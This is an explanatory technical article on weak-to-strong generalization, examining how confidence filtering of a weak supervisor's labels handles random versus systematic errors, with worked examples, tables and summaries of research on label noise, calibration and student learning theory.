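# Confidence Filtering When a Weak Supervisor's Errors Are Systematic Rather Than Random

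## Weak supervisors, confidence scores and two kinds of error

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on the answers of a less capable one and ends up outperforming it. Researchers at OpenAI named it in 2023 while studying a problem they expected to face later, in which people would have to supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge. Because that situation was hard to study directly, they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the system being supervised.

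Some of the small model's answers used to train the large model are wrong. A common safeguard is to train only on the answers that the small model gave with high confidence. This works to the extent that the wrong answers have low confidence. But a small model can also get a whole category of examples wrong with high confidence, and filtering by confidence doesn't remove those mistakes.

### The training setup

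*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that later studies have largely kept. It needs a dataset with correct labels and two pretrained models of different sizes.

1. Split the dataset in half. Fine-tune the small model (that is, continue its training on this one task) on the first half, using the correct labels. The result is the weak supervisor.
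2. Run the weak supervisor on the second half. Its predictions are the weak labels. A hard label is a single answer, such as "yes"; a soft label is a probability, such as 0.8 for "yes".
3. Fine-tune the large model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the correct ones. The result is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, the best that the student could be expected to reach.

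Burns and colleagues ran this on 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles, and on predictions of which chatbot reply a person would prefer. For the language datasets, they used soft labels and kept questions that shared a passage in the same half, so the supervisor never labelled a question about a passage it had trained on. The correct labels in step 4 are available only because this is an experiment, and nobody would have them in the situation it imitates.

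The student might outperform its supervisor because a large pretrained model already has much of the knowledge a task requires, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task it is. But the student might not do better, because the training objective rewards it for reproducing the weak labels, including their mistakes.

The usual measure of the outcome is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

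In one of the image-classification experiments by Burns and colleagues, the weak supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was right on 56.6% of the test images. A student built on a much stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the student trained on correct labels, for a PGR of about 0.415.

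A PGR of 0 means that the student only matched its supervisor, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling. The PGR can also be negative. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on a 7-billion-parameter model's labels for questions about everyday ethics. The supervisor scored 79.0%, the ceiling was 84.2%, and the student scored 67.2%, which gives a PGR below −2. That figure is so extreme partly because the denominator, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, was only about five points, so a PGR is easier to interpret alongside the accuracies behind it. When the supervisor beats the ceiling, as in some of Guo and Yang's pairings, the PGR is meaningless.

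PGR is still the standard metric. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude, working as research agents, reached 0.97 after five more days.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a number meant to show how likely a weak label is to be right. For a yes-or-no classifier, the simplest choice is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, so a soft label of 0.8 for "yes" becomes a hard "yes" with a score of 0.8. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard score for a written answer, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, or word pieces. The product shrinks with every token, which penalises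 long answers, so many methods adjust it for length.

A confidence score can also come from agreement between a model's answers. The model is asked the same question several times, with some randomness in how it generates text, and the score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an answer that appears in 6 of 10 samples and so scores 0.6. Guo and Yang instead vary the question, by shuffling the order of multiple-choice options or having another model paraphrase it, and compare the answers. In their example, five versions of a question produce the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, so "10%" scores 2/5. They summarise the spread with entropy, which is zero when all the answers match and largest when they all differ. For these five answers it is about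 1.05, against a maximum of 1.61. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it would work on a human annotator too.

The approach that takes the least computation is to ask the model for a score, with a prompt such as "On a scale from 0% to 100%, how certain are you?" According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), such scores shift with the wording of the prompt, and prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence. *Confidence over Time* (2026) adds a fourth family of methods, which estimate confidence from the model's internal activations. These methods can require a lot of computation or a large set of checked examples from the same domain.

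These scores differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, compared three of them on the language model Llama3-8B-Instruct and a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement across samples scored 0.891, token probability 0.694 and self-report 0.636. Agreement also scored highest on the other datasets, though it reached only 0.745 on a set of factual questions.

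### Filtering and calibration

Confidence filtering trains the student only on the weak labels whose confidence scores pass a cutoff. The examples kept are called the retained set. Researchers usually set the cutoff as a share of the data. Burns and colleagues kept the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. Choosing within classes stops one answer from crowding out the other. Guo and Yang kept the half of their questions with the lowest entropy. They also tried a softer variant that keeps every answer and weights it in training by its score. By the time Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, training on confident weak labels had become one of the baselines that a new method has to beat.

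People most often cite calibration as the reason to trust a filter. A score is well calibrated when it matches actual accuracy, so that 90% of the labels scored 0.9 are right, and likewise at every other value. Liu and colleagues distinguish calibration from ranking, the ability of a score to place right answers above wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other. A supervisor that is right three times in four and scores every label 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for filtering because they are all the same. A supervisor that scored every correct label 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5 would be badly calibrated, yet a cutoff at 0.55 would remove all of its mistakes.

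Burns and colleagues report that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, but calibration only describes average accuracy. If a calibrated supervisor gives a thousand labels a score of 0.9, a hundred of them will be wrong, whether those mistakes are scattered over every kind of input or all fall on the same kind. These two cases produce very different training sets for a student that learns from patterns.

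### Two distinctions between errors

People tend to confuse whether a wrong label is a systematic or random error with whether it came with a high confidence score. An error is systematic if it follows from something in the input, so that a student could learn to reproduce it, and random if nothing in the input predicts it. Either kind of error can come with high or low confidence, as the following table shows for a volunteer who sorts an animal shelter's photographs into cats and dogs and ticks "sure" or "not sure" for each.

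| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Random error** | The screen flickers before the volunteer has seen the photograph. She guesses "cat", wrongly, and ticks "not sure". | The volunteer sees a dog, clicks "cat" by a slip of the hand, and ticks "sure". |
| **Systematic error** | Fluffy puppies puzzle the volunteer. She labels every one of them "cat" and ticks "not sure" each time. | The volunteer has only ever met black dogs and white cats. She labels every white dog "cat" and ticks "sure". |

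The white dog example comes from Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. In their version, an image classifier trains on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Because colour separates the two animals perfectly, the classifier may rely on colour alone and label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. They call low-confidence errors "known unknowns" and high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". Their method for finding unknown unknowns assumes that errors due to biased training data cluster in particular regions of the input space. This assumption suits the white dogs but would fail for slips of the hand, which are just as confident and could turn up anywhere.

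Self-consistent errors in language models are easily confused with systematic errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Their test compares the model's default answer with 15 further samples and requires all of them to mean the same thing. Any agreement score computed from those samples will be at its maximum, so a filter on agreement keeps the mistake. But these errors are consistent across repeated answers to one question, while a systematic error is a pattern across different questions. If a model names the wrong author for one novel 15 times out of 15, it has made a confident error. The error is systematic only if the model makes similar mistakes on a recognisable group of novels, such as those published under a pseudonym. Tan and colleagues leave the cause of self-consistent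 errors open, and mention widespread misconceptions in the training data as one possibility.

Whether an error counts as random or systematic also depends on the student. If a small model always picks its most probable answer, its label depends only on the input, so in principle a copy of the small model could predict every mistake. But the pattern matters for training only if the student can learn it from the examples it gets. Burns and colleagues likewise write that the structure of the errors must be considered in relation to the particular strong model.

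### Instance-dependent noise

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes the three usual models of label noise. In symmetric noise, every label has the same probability δ of flipping, and a flipped label is equally likely to become any other class. In class-conditional noise, the probability depends on the true class, so cats may be mislabelled as dogs more often than as trucks, but every cat has the same chance of being mislabelled. In instance-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label, P(ỹ | x, y), depends on the individual input x as well as its true class y. One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a dog that loses contrast until only a silhouette remains, which makes "cat" the likelier label.

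Simulations of this third kind closely resemble the weak-to-strong setup. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) trained "rater" models on one part of a dataset with correct labels and used them to label other images, as in steps 1 and 2 above. They then measured the distance between these labels and those of human annotators, after adjusting the human labels to the same error rate. At the lowest noise level the distance was 0.180, compared with 0.196 for class-conditional flipping and 0.207 for symmetric flipping. The order was the same at higher noise levels. The model-made errors were therefore closer to human errors than either kind of flipping was, though by modest margins.

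Instance-dependent noise is a broader category than systematic error. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of blurry X-rays, which get more wrong labels than clear ones. Which of the blurry ones are mislabelled may still be largely chance. The paper also states a condition that helps to distinguish such noise from systematic error. In a two-class problem, the noisy label still carries information about the true one if, for inputs of a given kind, the rate at which positives are labelled negative and the rate at which negatives are labelled positive add up to less than 1. If readers miss 30% of the diseased cases among blurry X-rays and raise a false alarm on 20% of the healthy ones, the sum is 0.5 and the labels remain useful. The colour-based classifier labels every white dog a cat and no white cat a dog, so its sum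 for white animals is exactly 1 and its labels carry no information about which white animals are dogs.

Burns and colleagues describe their weak supervisors' errors as instance-dependent and much harder to address than uniform noise. They also compare the setting to removing a bias from training data without knowing in advance what the bias is. Confidence filtering is appealing partly because it doesn't require that knowledge. However, it removes only the mistakes that came with low scores and keeps those that came with high ones.

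## What a confidence threshold does to correct and wrong labels

A filter removes wrong labels at one rate and correct labels at another. Together, these two rates determine how good the remaining labels are.

### The retention formula

Suppose that a share e of the supervisor's labels is wrong, and that a cutoff keeps a share r_c of the correct labels and a share r_w of the wrong ones. The wrong labels that pass then make up e × r_w of the original labels, and the correct labels that pass make up (1 − e) × r_c. By Bayes' rule, the error rate of the retained set, e′, is the wrong part divided by the whole:

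e′ = (e × r_w) / (e × r_w + (1 − e) × r_c)

The denominator is the coverage, the share of all labels that pass. Dividing the wrong labels by the correct ones gives a shorter version:

e′ / (1 − e′) = (e / (1 − e)) × (r_w / r_c)

Filtering multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct labels by r_w / r_c, where r_w and r_c are the fractions of wrong and correct labels that pass the threshold. It therefore improves purity only if wrong labels pass less often than correct ones. If both pass equally often, the error rate stays the same however strict the threshold is. If wrong labels pass more often, purity falls.

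Huang, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, had two language models match garbled payment descriptions to the right merchant in a list of about twenty candidates, or answer that the list had no match. The models judged 2,000 descriptions that experts had already annotated, and the researchers kept a label only when the models agreed on it. With a cutoff of 0.70 on the models' stated confidence, the models agreed on a merchant 1,100 times and were wrong 12 times. Raising the cutoff to 0.86 left 938 of these labels, 5 of them wrong. The stricter cutoff therefore kept about 86% of the correct merchant labels and 42% of the wrong ones, and reduced the error rate from 1.1% to 0.5%.

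### An example with 10,000 labels

The numbers in this example are illustrations, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A supervisor labels 10,000 examples and gets 3,000 of them wrong.

Suppose first that the wrong labels are random flips unrelated to the score, like the slips of the hand in the animal shelter. A filter that keeps half of the 10,000 labels will keep about 3,500 correct ones and 1,500 wrong ones, so the error rate is still 30% and half of the data is gone. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026), a study of weak labels for medical images, gives a way to estimate this loss. When errors are independent of one another, each weak label is worth a fraction of a correct label, equal to the share of the information about the true answer that it carries. For a balanced yes-or-no task with 30% random flips, the paper's formula gives a fraction of about 0.12. The 10,000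 labels are then worth about 1,190 correct ones, and the 5,000 left after filtering are worth about 590.

Now suppose that 2,000 of the 3,000 wrong labels are diffuse errors, scattered over every kind of input and mostly low in confidence. The other 1,000 are systematic errors that the supervisor made with high confidence. The filter keeps 60% of the correct labels, 10% of the diffuse errors and 90% of the systematic ones.

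| | Before filtering | Share kept | After filtering | Share of retained set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 7,000 | 60% | 4,200 | 79% |
| Diffuse errors | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 4% |
| Confident systematic errors | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 17% |
| All labels | 10,000 | 53% | 5,300 | 100% |

The filter lowers the total error rate, the usual measure of success, from 30% to about 21%. But systematic errors rise from 10% to 17% of the training data, and from a third to about 82% of all errors. Filtering concentrates these confident mistakes even though it removes 100 of them, because it removes a larger fraction of everything else.

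The filter also discarded 2,800 correct labels to remove 1,900 wrong ones. There were 7,000 correct labels, so a filter that ranked every correct label above every wrong one could have kept 5,300 labels with no errors.

A category's share after filtering is its original share multiplied by its retention rate and divided by the overall retention rate. For the systematic errors, that is 10% × 90 / 53, or about 17%. Filtering increases their share only if it keeps them at a higher rate than labels overall. In this mixture, with the other categories' retention rates fixed, that happens when the filter keeps more than about 49% of the systematic errors.

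Systematic errors become a larger share of all errors whenever the filter keeps them at a higher rate than diffuse errors. If the filter kept 30% of systematic errors and 10% of diffuse ones, systematic errors would fall from 10% to about 6% of the training data but rise from a third to 60% of all errors. If both kinds scored equally low and the filter kept 10% of each, systematic errors would fall to 2% of the data and remain a third of all errors.

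A filter can also raise the total error rate if most of the errors are confident. With 500 diffuse errors and 2,500 systematic ones, and the same retention rates as in the table, 2,300 wrong labels would remain alongside the 4,200 correct ones. The error rate would rise from 30% to about 35%.

The total error rate can be misleading because the two kinds of error affect training differently. In the model that Xu and colleagues use, independent errors average out as the number of labels grows, while systematic errors set a minimum student error that more weak labels cannot reduce. In the table, 1,800 of the 1,900 wrong labels that the filter removed were diffuse and would partly have averaged out anyway. Whether a student copies the remaining 900 depends on how easily it can learn their pattern.

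A similar shift happened with real labels in the merchant study. Huang and colleagues recorded "no match" when both models declined to name a merchant, but in 46 cases the list did contain the merchant. No cutoff removed these 46 wrong labels. In 43 of them, neither model had proposed a merchant, so there was no confidence score for a choice to compare with the cutoff. Raising the cutoff for named merchants from 0.70 to 0.86 reduced the wrong names from 12 to 5, so wrong "no match" labels rose from 79% to 90% of all errors. Overall purity rose only from 96.77% to 96.88%. The study doesn't establish why both models failed on the 46 cases, so these errors may not follow a pattern that a student could learn.

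Raising the cutoff for "no match" labels from 0.80 to a stricter 0.86 added 64 of these labels, 40 of which were wrong. The number rose because an answer counted as "no match" when the model's confidence in the merchant it named was below the cutoff. Low confidence in that merchant was poor evidence that the list had no match. The filter also set aside 367 descriptions, and at least one of the two models had the right answer for 358 of them.

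### When a stricter cutoff lowers accuracy

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, worked out conditions under which a stricter confidence cutoff raises or lowers accuracy. They studied classifiers that withhold answers below the cutoff, but the same arithmetic applies to filtering weak labels. An example's margin is the model's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if its answer is wrong. A cutoff τ keeps correct answers with margins of at least τ and wrong answers with margins of −τ or below.

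Their main result covers margins with a symmetric distribution that also meets a technical condition, which the normal distribution satisfies. For these margins, raising the cutoff raises accuracy if the model was right at least half of the time before filtering, and lowers it otherwise.

If margins (positive when the label is correct) follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is right on 84% of examples. Keeping only examples whose margin is at least 1 in absolute value raises accuracy on the kept examples to 96%. If the mean is −0.5, the model is right on 31% of examples, and the same cutoff lowers accuracy to 18%.

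One model can show both effects at once if it is right on most inputs but wrong on most inputs of a certain kind. When Jones and colleagues raised the cutoff for a classifier that predicted hair colour from celebrity photographs, average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell on the group of photographs where the classifier did worst. On a dataset of sentence pairs, filtering helped every group, but unequally. When the model answered only half of the examples, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst. Their theorem doesn't explain the results on two other datasets, where the worst group started above 50% but its margins were skewed towards confident errors, and accuracy on it first rose and then fell.

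### What calibration guarantees

Perfect calibration rules out some of these outcomes, because the purity of a retained set then equals the average score of its labels. A cutoff of 0.9 leaves a set that is at least 90% correct, apart from chance variation, and raising the cutoff cannot lower purity. In the retention formula, r_w never exceeds r_c over the data as a whole with perfect calibration, so filtering could not cause the rise in total error rate from 30% to 35% in the example with 2,500 systematic errors.

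The mixture in the table can occur even if the supervisor is calibrated. Suppose it gave a score of 0.79 to each of the 5,300 retained labels and 0.60 to each of the 4,700 discarded labels. These scores would be almost exactly calibrated, because 79% of the retained labels and 60% of the discarded ones are correct. Filtering would still raise the share of systematic errors in the training data from 10% to 17%.

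An average can also hide a small group of labels that are nearly all wrong. In another illustration, a supervisor scores 5,300 labels at 0.95, and 5,035 (95%) of them are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. But 200 of the labels are for photographs of white dogs, and 180 of those are wrongly labeled "cat". The other 5,100 labels contain only 85 mistakes, so they are about 98% correct, which offsets the white dogs in the average. A student trained on this set would see the wrong label for 90% of the white dogs. In general, a set that is 95% correct can contain a group whose labels are all wrong, as long as that group is no more than 5% of the set.

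Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, describe a classifier that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. If 60% of them have cancer, the classifier is calibrated, but everyone in one subgroup could have the disease and only 20% of another. This hidden variation is called grouping loss. For a squared-error measure, it is the variance of the true probabilities among examples with the same score. They estimated a lower bound on it by dividing examples with similar scores into regions and comparing the average outcomes. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

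*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stronger requirement, multicalibration, as a standard of fairness. Multicalibration means calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. If the collection included white dogs, the supervisor would have to score its labels for them at about 0.1, and a filter would drop them. However, the collection has to include the group, the group has to be large enough to measure, and the method needs some correct labels to learn from.

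The choice of groups for multicalibration matters. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, scored answers from the language model Qwen3-8B with a predictor multicalibrated over question topics. Computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80% had an average score of 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were right, so the scores looked calibrated. But when the written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% of the final answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The two sets had almost the same average scores, 75.6% and 76.4%, so a cutoff at 70% would have kept both. Adding groups based on the written reasoning reduced the squared error of the scores by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks.

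Correcting a miscalibrated supervisor may not change which labels a filter keeps. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that many recalibration methods stretch or squeeze the scores without changing their order. After this kind of recalibration, a filter that keeps the top 20% of labels will keep the same ones. With a fixed cutoff such as 0.9, the number of labels that pass can change, but not their ranking. On a dataset of images in 100 categories, Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, a standard method that divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It improved calibration but left the gap between the actual filter and an ideal one largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most, because it changed which examples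 ranked highest.

A score can also detect one kind of error well and another badly. Tan and colleagues tested the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's repeated answers to a set of science questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, entropy scored 0.88 at separating correct answers from errors that varied between samples, but 0.46 at separating correct answers from self-consistent errors. Across possible cutoffs, a filter based on entropy would keep self-consistent errors about as often as correct answers.

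## Which of the supervisor's errors the student copies

More data helps a student average out random errors but not errors that follow a pattern. Whether the student copies these systematic errors depends on what it can represent and how it is trained.

### Random flips

Take a yes-or-no task in which every weak label has the same probability r of flipping, whatever the input. Let p be the true probability that a given kind of input has the label 1. The student sees a 1 either because the true label is 1 and did not flip, or because the true label is 0 and did:

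observed probability = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p

At r = 0.3 this is 0.3 + 0.4p. A true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66, 0.2 becomes 0.38, and 0.5 stays the same. As long as r is below one half, the flips pull every probability towards one half but never past it. A student that learned the observed probabilities exactly would give the same answers as one trained on correct labels, but with less confidence.

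Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, prove this for students that can represent any function of the input, trained with any standard classification loss (the formula that penalises mistakes during training). Less flexible students have no such guarantee. The paper cites Long and Servedio (2010), who constructed data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but on which random label flips reduce a linear student to chance if it trains with a common convex loss such as logistic loss. Squared loss avoids this problem, and strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, also protects most standard learners.

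The student can tolerate more flips when there are more classes. If wrong labels are spread evenly over ten classes, the correct class remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general condition for tolerating this kind of noise. If the penalties for a prediction, summed over all possible labels, come to the same total for every prediction, then with unlimited data the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the correct labels.

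Training the student doesn't require an estimate of how many labels are wrong. According to *Label Noise Ignorance Is Bliss* (2024), training as if every label were correct is close to the best possible strategy in the worst case. The paper used this approach to fit a linear classifier to the features of a pretrained image model, and achieved state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-N, a set of photographs labeled by people.

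### What random flips cost in data

Random flips make learning slower. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows why with a simple classifier that codes the two labels as +1 and −1, multiplies each example's features by its label, and averages the results. Flips at rate r multiply this average by 1 − 2r. This weakens the signal but doesn't change the average's direction, so the classifier gives the same answers.

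At r = 0.3 the signal is 0.4 times its original size. The chance variation in an average of n labels shrinks as 1/√n, so detecting the smaller signal equally well takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels. In general the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2r)², which gives a multiplier of about 1.6 at 10% flips and 100 at 45%. By this rule, 10,000 labels with 30% flips are worth about 1,600 correct ones.

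The figure of 1,600 differs from the earlier estimate of about 1,190 because it is based on the number of labels needed to detect an overall pattern, while Xu, James and Ryu's formula measures how much each label reveals about its own true answer.

Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, reach the same growth rate through a general guarantee. They correct the loss for the flips, which for right-or-wrong scoring means subtracting the flip rate r and dividing by 1 − 2r. The division stretches the range of the loss and weakens the guarantee on the student's error in proportion, so the student still learns at the usual 1/√n rate but with a larger constant. Their general lower bound on how much flips multiply the number of labels needed is smaller, at 1/(1 − 2r), or 2.5 at 30% flips. Under that bound, the 10,000 labels could be worth as many as 4,000 correct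 ones, so 1,600 is an approximation.

### Errors that depend on the input

The formula for random flips also works when r differs from one kind of input to another. If the supervisor labels 90% of white dogs "cat", r is 0.9 for white dogs and 1 − 2r is −0.8. The negative sign means that the most common label for white dogs is wrong, so averaging fails for them.

Suppose a student answers each kind of input with the majority of the weak labels it has seen for it. The supervisor mislabels black dogs at random 30% of the time, so the student has a 70% chance of being right about them after one label, 84% after five and 98% after 25. The supervisor mislabels white dogs 90% of the time, so the student's chance of being right about them is 10% after one label, 0.9% after five and practically zero after 25. More data therefore corrects the random errors but makes the student copy the systematic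 ones more exactly.

This student can represent any pattern in the labels, but a real student's representation of its inputs makes some patterns easy to learn and others impossible. Several theoretical papers have worked out how this affects which errors the student copies.

### Errors the student can express

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn a linear function of fixed features, such as a pretrained network in which only the final linear layer is trained. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth.

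Write the supervisor's predictions as f + d, where f is the true function and d is the supervisor's error at each input. The student fits f + d as closely as its features allow. Because the student is linear, the result is the sum of its best fit to f and its best fit to d. The student's error therefore has two sources:

student's error = floor + expressible part of the supervisor's error

The floor is the error that would remain if the student trained on correct labels, because its features cannot represent f perfectly. The expressible part is the average squared size of the student's best fit to d. The student's error is the sum of the two, with no cross term, because the residual of a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with everything the student can express. The supervisor's error is the sum of the same expressible part and an inexpressible part, which the student does not copy. The student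 beats its supervisor when the inexpressible part is larger than the floor.

Li and Cai illustrate this with two cases in which the supervisor's error is 5 and the floor is 2. In both, the error has one component of size 4 and one of size 1. The cases differ only in which component the student can express.

| | Student can express the small component | Student can express the large component |
|---|---|---|
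| Supervisor's error | 5 | 5 |
| Expressible part | 1 | 4 |
| Floor | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error | 3 | 6 |

In the first case the student improves on its supervisor by 2, and in the second it is worse by 1. The supervisor's accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases, and Li and Cai show that we can't always tell from unlabelled data alone whether the student will gain. If we know only the supervisor's error and the floor, the student's error could be anywhere from the floor to the floor plus the supervisor's error. In a simulation with many supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured.

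A more capable student may copy more of its supervisor's errors, because better features lower the floor but can also let the student express more of those errors. A student that can express everything has a floor of 0, but it also reproduces its supervisor exactly, since there are no errors it cannot express. A pretrained image model can surely represent coat colour, so a student built on one could learn a supervisor's mistake of calling white dogs cats.

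The formula is exact only for plain least-squares fitting. Many students are trained with a method that deliberately underfits, and for these the supervisor's mistakes can partly cancel the student's own. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the true value is 1 and the student always answers half the value of its label. A supervisor that wrongly answers 2 therefore produces a student that correctly answers 1, while a perfect supervisor produces a student that answers 0.5.

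### Misfit

The student's disagreement with the weak labels can indicate how much of the supervisor's error it has left behind. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this disagreement misfit and measure it as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Their main theorem is:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

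The theorem assumes squared loss, a student that fits the weak labels as well as it can, and a true function that the student could represent, so the floor is 0. It also assumes that the student's set of functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear students meet this condition, and for them the inequality becomes an equality and misfit equals the inexpressible part in Li and Cai's formula. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student can express 1 of it, the misfit is 4 and the student's error is 1.

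The assumption about the floor matters because, in the case where the student's error was 6, part of the student's disagreement with its labels comes from truths it cannot represent. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues allows for a small floor and a limited number of labels, but it has extra error terms.

They tested the result on predictions of molecular properties. The strong model was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were two-layer networks with much less pretraining. Across three datasets, the student's gain closely followed its misfit. On the one that concerned how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the student's error exceeded the theorem's limit for all eight supervisors, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. The extra terms were therefore not negligible, although the student with the lowest limit had the lowest error.

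These theorems do not cover ordinary classifiers, because converting a classifier's outputs into probabilities makes the set of functions non-convex. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirements of convexity and a zero floor. Its inequality covers a family of losses that includes the standard one for training classifiers, but it holds only on average over the randomness of training and adds a remainder term. This term is zero when the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to that student.

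This suggests a limit on what the student can correct. If supervisors trained on different samples of data make different mistakes, their average is better than any one of them. But if they have all seen only black dogs and white cats, their average also labels white dogs as cats, and a student that matches it will do the same.

### The order in which a student learns

A student that could express all of its supervisor's errors may still stop training before it learns them. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for linear regression with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little after each example or small batch. The paper ranks the directions in the student's feature space by how much the inputs vary along them. The student learns the directions with large variation first and may never learn those with little.

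The student inherits the supervisor's error in full in the directions it has learned. In the remaining directions, their bound on the student's error multiplies the inherited error by 4δ², where δ is a small number that also sets the boundary between the two groups. With δ = 0.1, the student would inherit at most 4% of the supervisor's error in the unlearned directions.

The student can therefore beat its supervisor when the task depends on a few directions that it learns early and much of the supervisor's error lies in the others. Longer training eventually makes the student worse, because it learns more directions and copies the errors in them. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the student did best at an intermediate point in training.

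In this analysis, the errors that the student avoids copying come from training the supervisor on a limited sample. Once the supervisor is trained, these errors are a fixed function of the input, so a student could in principle learn them, but they are spread over many directions that the student learns late or not at all. The theorem that guarantees an improvement assumes that both models can represent everything the task requires, which rules out blind spots in the supervisor.

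Wu and colleagues treat blind spots separately and find that they cause an error that remains even with infinite data. Suppose the true answer is a + b, where a and b are uncorrelated features of the input, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the supervisor can detect only a. Its labels then equal a, so a student that could use both features learns to ignore b. The student's average squared error is 1 however many labels it receives, while correct labels would have brought it to 0.

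The main gap in all this work is nonlinear fine-tuning, which changes the student's internal features as well as its final layer. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their language models this way, and Li and Cai note that it breaks the linearity their formula depends on. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models behaves approximately like linear regression on fixed features, and Charikar and colleagues found a similar relationship between gain and misfit in some non-convex experiments. But if the features change during training, the student may become able to express a mistake that it could not express at the start. The theory fits linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's frozen activations, much better than it fits fully fine-tuned students.

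### What this means for filtering

These theorems concern students that train on all of the supervisor's labels. Together with the arithmetic of confidence thresholds, they suggest that filtering helps least with the errors that do the most lasting damage. A filter easily removes diffuse, low-confidence errors, but a student with enough data would have averaged most of them out anyway. The filter keeps confident systematic errors, and the student copies as many of them as it can express and has time to learn.

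The earlier example of 10,000 labels can show the size of the effect. It had 7,000 correct labels, 2,000 diffuse errors and 1,000 confident systematic errors. Suppose the data contains 1,100 white dogs, which account for all 1,000 systematic errors, and the other 100 white dogs are labeled correctly.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among white dogs | 1,000 of 1,100 (91%) | 900 of 960 (94%) |
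| Wrong labels among other animals | 2,000 of 8,900 (22%) | 200 of 4,340 (5%) |
| Wrong labels overall | 30% | 21% |
| Accuracy of a student with ample data | 89% | 89% |

A student with enough data to learn the majority label for each kind of animal gets every white dog wrong and every other animal right. It does so with or without the filter, even though filtering makes the labels nine percentage points more accurate.

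A filter can still remove systematic errors if the supervisor has low confidence in them, as with the volunteer's guesses about fluffy puppies. This helps because more data would not have corrected them. The student then has few or no labels for puppies and has to rely on what it learned in pretraining and from other animals. A confident systematic error may pass the filter and still not be copied if the student's features cannot express it or its training ends too soon. Filtering also leaves fewer examples to train on, which in Wu and colleagues' analysis could act as a form of early stopping. That would help most with errors in the directions that the student learns last, and least with an obvious cue such as coat colour.

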